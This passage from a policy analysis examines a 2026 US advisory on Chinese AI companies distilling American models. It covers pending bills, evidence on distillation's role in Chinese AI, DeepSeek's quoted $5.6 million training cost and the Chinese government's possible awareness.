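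Congress has a bill along these lines, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would order an assessment of foreign distillation, create a public list of those responsible and authorize Entity List placement and sanctions against them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

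*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes critics' concern that the US bill against AI model theft relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service as evidence, since these are private contracts that companies can rewrite at any time. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They would also require the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list, which would have improved the advisory too.

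The administration has acted more cautiously than its language suggests. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the administration had listed no one for distillation by mid-October. China's promise of countermeasures may be part of the reason. According to Just Security, China's strongest means of retaliation is restricting critical minerals, which it has done before.

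Z.AI's history also casts doubt on how much a listing would achieve. The Commerce Department put the company, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. If the agencies are right, it distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the following year. The list mainly controls goods and technology sent to a company, and Z.AI could still reach American models through false accounts.

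In October, six weeks after the advisory, two House members from different parties introduced a newer, softer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models.

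The most forceful measure so far is a Commerce Department rule on chips. Since 19 November, it has required licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule affects some of the same companies, though it doesn't punish anyone for distillation.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI?

The agencies infer from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. Scale and sophistication are evidence of how much effort the companies put into distillation, but not of how much it improved their models. A company might spend heavily on distillation and still get most of its model's ability from its engineers, its chips and the trillions of tokens of ordinary text in its training data.

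"Core" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company couldn't have built a competitive model without the outputs of American models, or only that distillation is a regular part of how the company works. Showing the first would take evidence of how the company would have done without those outputs. The second needs much weaker evidence, which Anthropic's reports on Alibaba and Moonshot largely provide.

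Toner's testimony contradicts the stronger reading. She told senators in April that distillation clearly helped Chinese companies but was unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor" in keeping them close behind American ones, and that public information did not show how significant it was. Toner spoke five months before the advisory and before Anthropic reported 190 million exchanges, so the agencies may have had information she lacked. They have not published any information that measures distillation's effect on a finished model.

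CNAS makes the best public case for distillation's importance. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if these campaigns weren't worthwhile. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to break their "reliance on shortcuts". China, it notes, has few equivalents of the American firms that sell expert-written training data, so its laboratories have more reason to take such data from Claude.

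CNAS also compares the amount of data extracted with the amount used to fine-tune R1. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. R1's entire set of fine-tuning examples held about 6.4 billion tokens, according to the research group Epoch AI. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted total would be larger by "orders of magnitude", but a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies did not take equal shares.

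| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |

The comparison uses DeepSeek's model as its reference point, but it supports the claim about MiniMax and Moonshot much better than the claim about DeepSeek. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was 80 times higher, but that traffic dates from July 2026, so it can't have influenced R1.

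Properly measuring how much distillation contributes to Chinese models would require an experiment like the one CNAS describes, in which the same model is trained twice, with and without the distilled data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that only the companies have. Examining the finished models doesn't settle the question, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be the easiest abilities to distil but are also the ones that a company short of money would develop first.

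SCSP's October report compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. The figures in the report's web companion are approximate.

| Date | Lead of the best American model, in points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| Fable 5 and Kimi K3, mid-2026 | 5 |

The gap nearly closed by January 2025, shortly after the agencies say the campaigns began. It then widened in 2025, when they say at least five of the companies were distilling. This does not fit a simple account in which more distillation brings China closer. But companies may have distilled unnoticed before late 2024, and the gap might have grown more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP warns that convergence "does not establish causation" and recognizes that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

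Events since October come closer to testing how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, because American providers have made it harder. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI was relying on outputs from American models to meet its schedule.

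This still comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model, and the delay doesn't show that Z.AI needs distillation to finish it. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older, smaller model and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Chips seem to matter at least as much as distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

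Public evidence therefore supports the view that distillation is important to several of these companies, but it does not show that they depend on it for most of their models' capabilities. The evidence is particularly limited for StepFun, about which no provider has published anything.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The agencies call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on the original V3. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final training run and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour.

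| Stage of training V3 | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total misleads anyone who takes it as the cost of creating V3 from nothing, as many people did in early 2025, but DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips used in the run, which would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

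The cost of distilled data would have been one of the smaller omissions. The next table shows what three billion tokens would cost at the developers' list prices for four models from the agencies' DeepSeek entry. It treats every token as output, which costs more than input.

| Teacher model | List price per million output tokens | Three billion tokens | Share of $5.576 million |
|---|---|---|---|
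| GPT-4o | $10 | $30,000 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $15 | $45,000 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | $60 | $180,000 | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $75 | $225,000 | 4.0% |

Only the two GPT models were available in time for the original V3. DeepSeek would have had to buy about 560 billion GPT-4o tokens to double the quoted figure, and a reseller would have charged less than the list price.

The agencies may mean what DeepSeek might have had to pay people to write its examples without a teacher model, rather than the purchase price. At a hypothetical $20 each, the 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune R1 would cost $16 million, almost three times the quoted figure. Or the agencies may want to count part of the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spent developing the teachers. Neither is a cost that DeepSeek paid and hid, though both are reasonable ways to describe what a distiller gains. SecureWorld notes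 that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own.

The objection also assumes that DeepSeek distilled the data. DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that its fine-tuning examples came from its own earlier models and that people checked some of them. It later denied deliberately using OpenAI's outputs. The agencies' criticism of the figure adds no evidence against that account.

### What Beijing knew

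The agencies write that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The standard meaning of "likely" in American intelligence analysis is a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies are using the word that way, they put the chance that the government didn't know at 20 to 45 percent.

Awareness is also the weakest of several roles that officials could have played.

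| Role | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Awareness | An official learns that a company trains on Claude's answers |
| Tolerance | The official could stop it and decides not to |
| Encouragement | A ministry lets companies know that it welcomes the practice |
| Direction | A ministry tells a company which American model to copy |

CyberScoop reports that Beijing's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. The claim of encouragement goes further than the agencies' executive summary, which mentions only awareness. SecureWorld calls even that awareness an inference and finds no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

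It matters when Beijing is supposed to have known about the distillation. David Sacks publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in January 2025, and China's commerce ministry defended Moonshot against a similar charge in July 2026, so by then officials certainly knew of the accusations. Evidence that they knew of the campaigns from inside the companies, or before the Americans complained, would be revealing, but the agencies have published none.

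Chinese authorities could have found out through the security assessment for public AI services, for example. It covers the sources of a model's training data, so a regulator could have asked about synthetic data. But a developer that hides its identity from Anthropic might not volunteer the details to a regulator either.

The evidence about state institutions is stronger but concerns other people. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patent applications. The review found that several military-linked institutions had collected American models' outputs. In one example Cheung gives, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police had an OpenAI model write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones and trained on the results.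 In another, members of a military unit used GPT-3.5 to teach smaller models to summarize computer code.

These papers show that parts of the Chinese state know the technique and use it on American models, but not that anyone in government knew what Moonshot or MiniMax was doing. Cheung also presents one paper as an attempt to hide distillation, but according to its title and his own note, it is about tampering with models that several parties train together. His descriptions of three other papers don't match the titles in his notes.

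State use of the finished models also doesn't prove that Beijing knew about the distillation. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. An army office can use DeepSeek without knowing where its training data came from, as DoorDash can with Kimi.

CNAS sees the similar methods of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as a sign of "possibly coordinated" efforts. But when companies buy from the same resellers, their methods will tend to look alike even without coordination. In her April testimony, Toner treated coordination and government assistance as open questions, and asked the FBI and the intelligence agencies to look for emails, messages and memos that could answer them.
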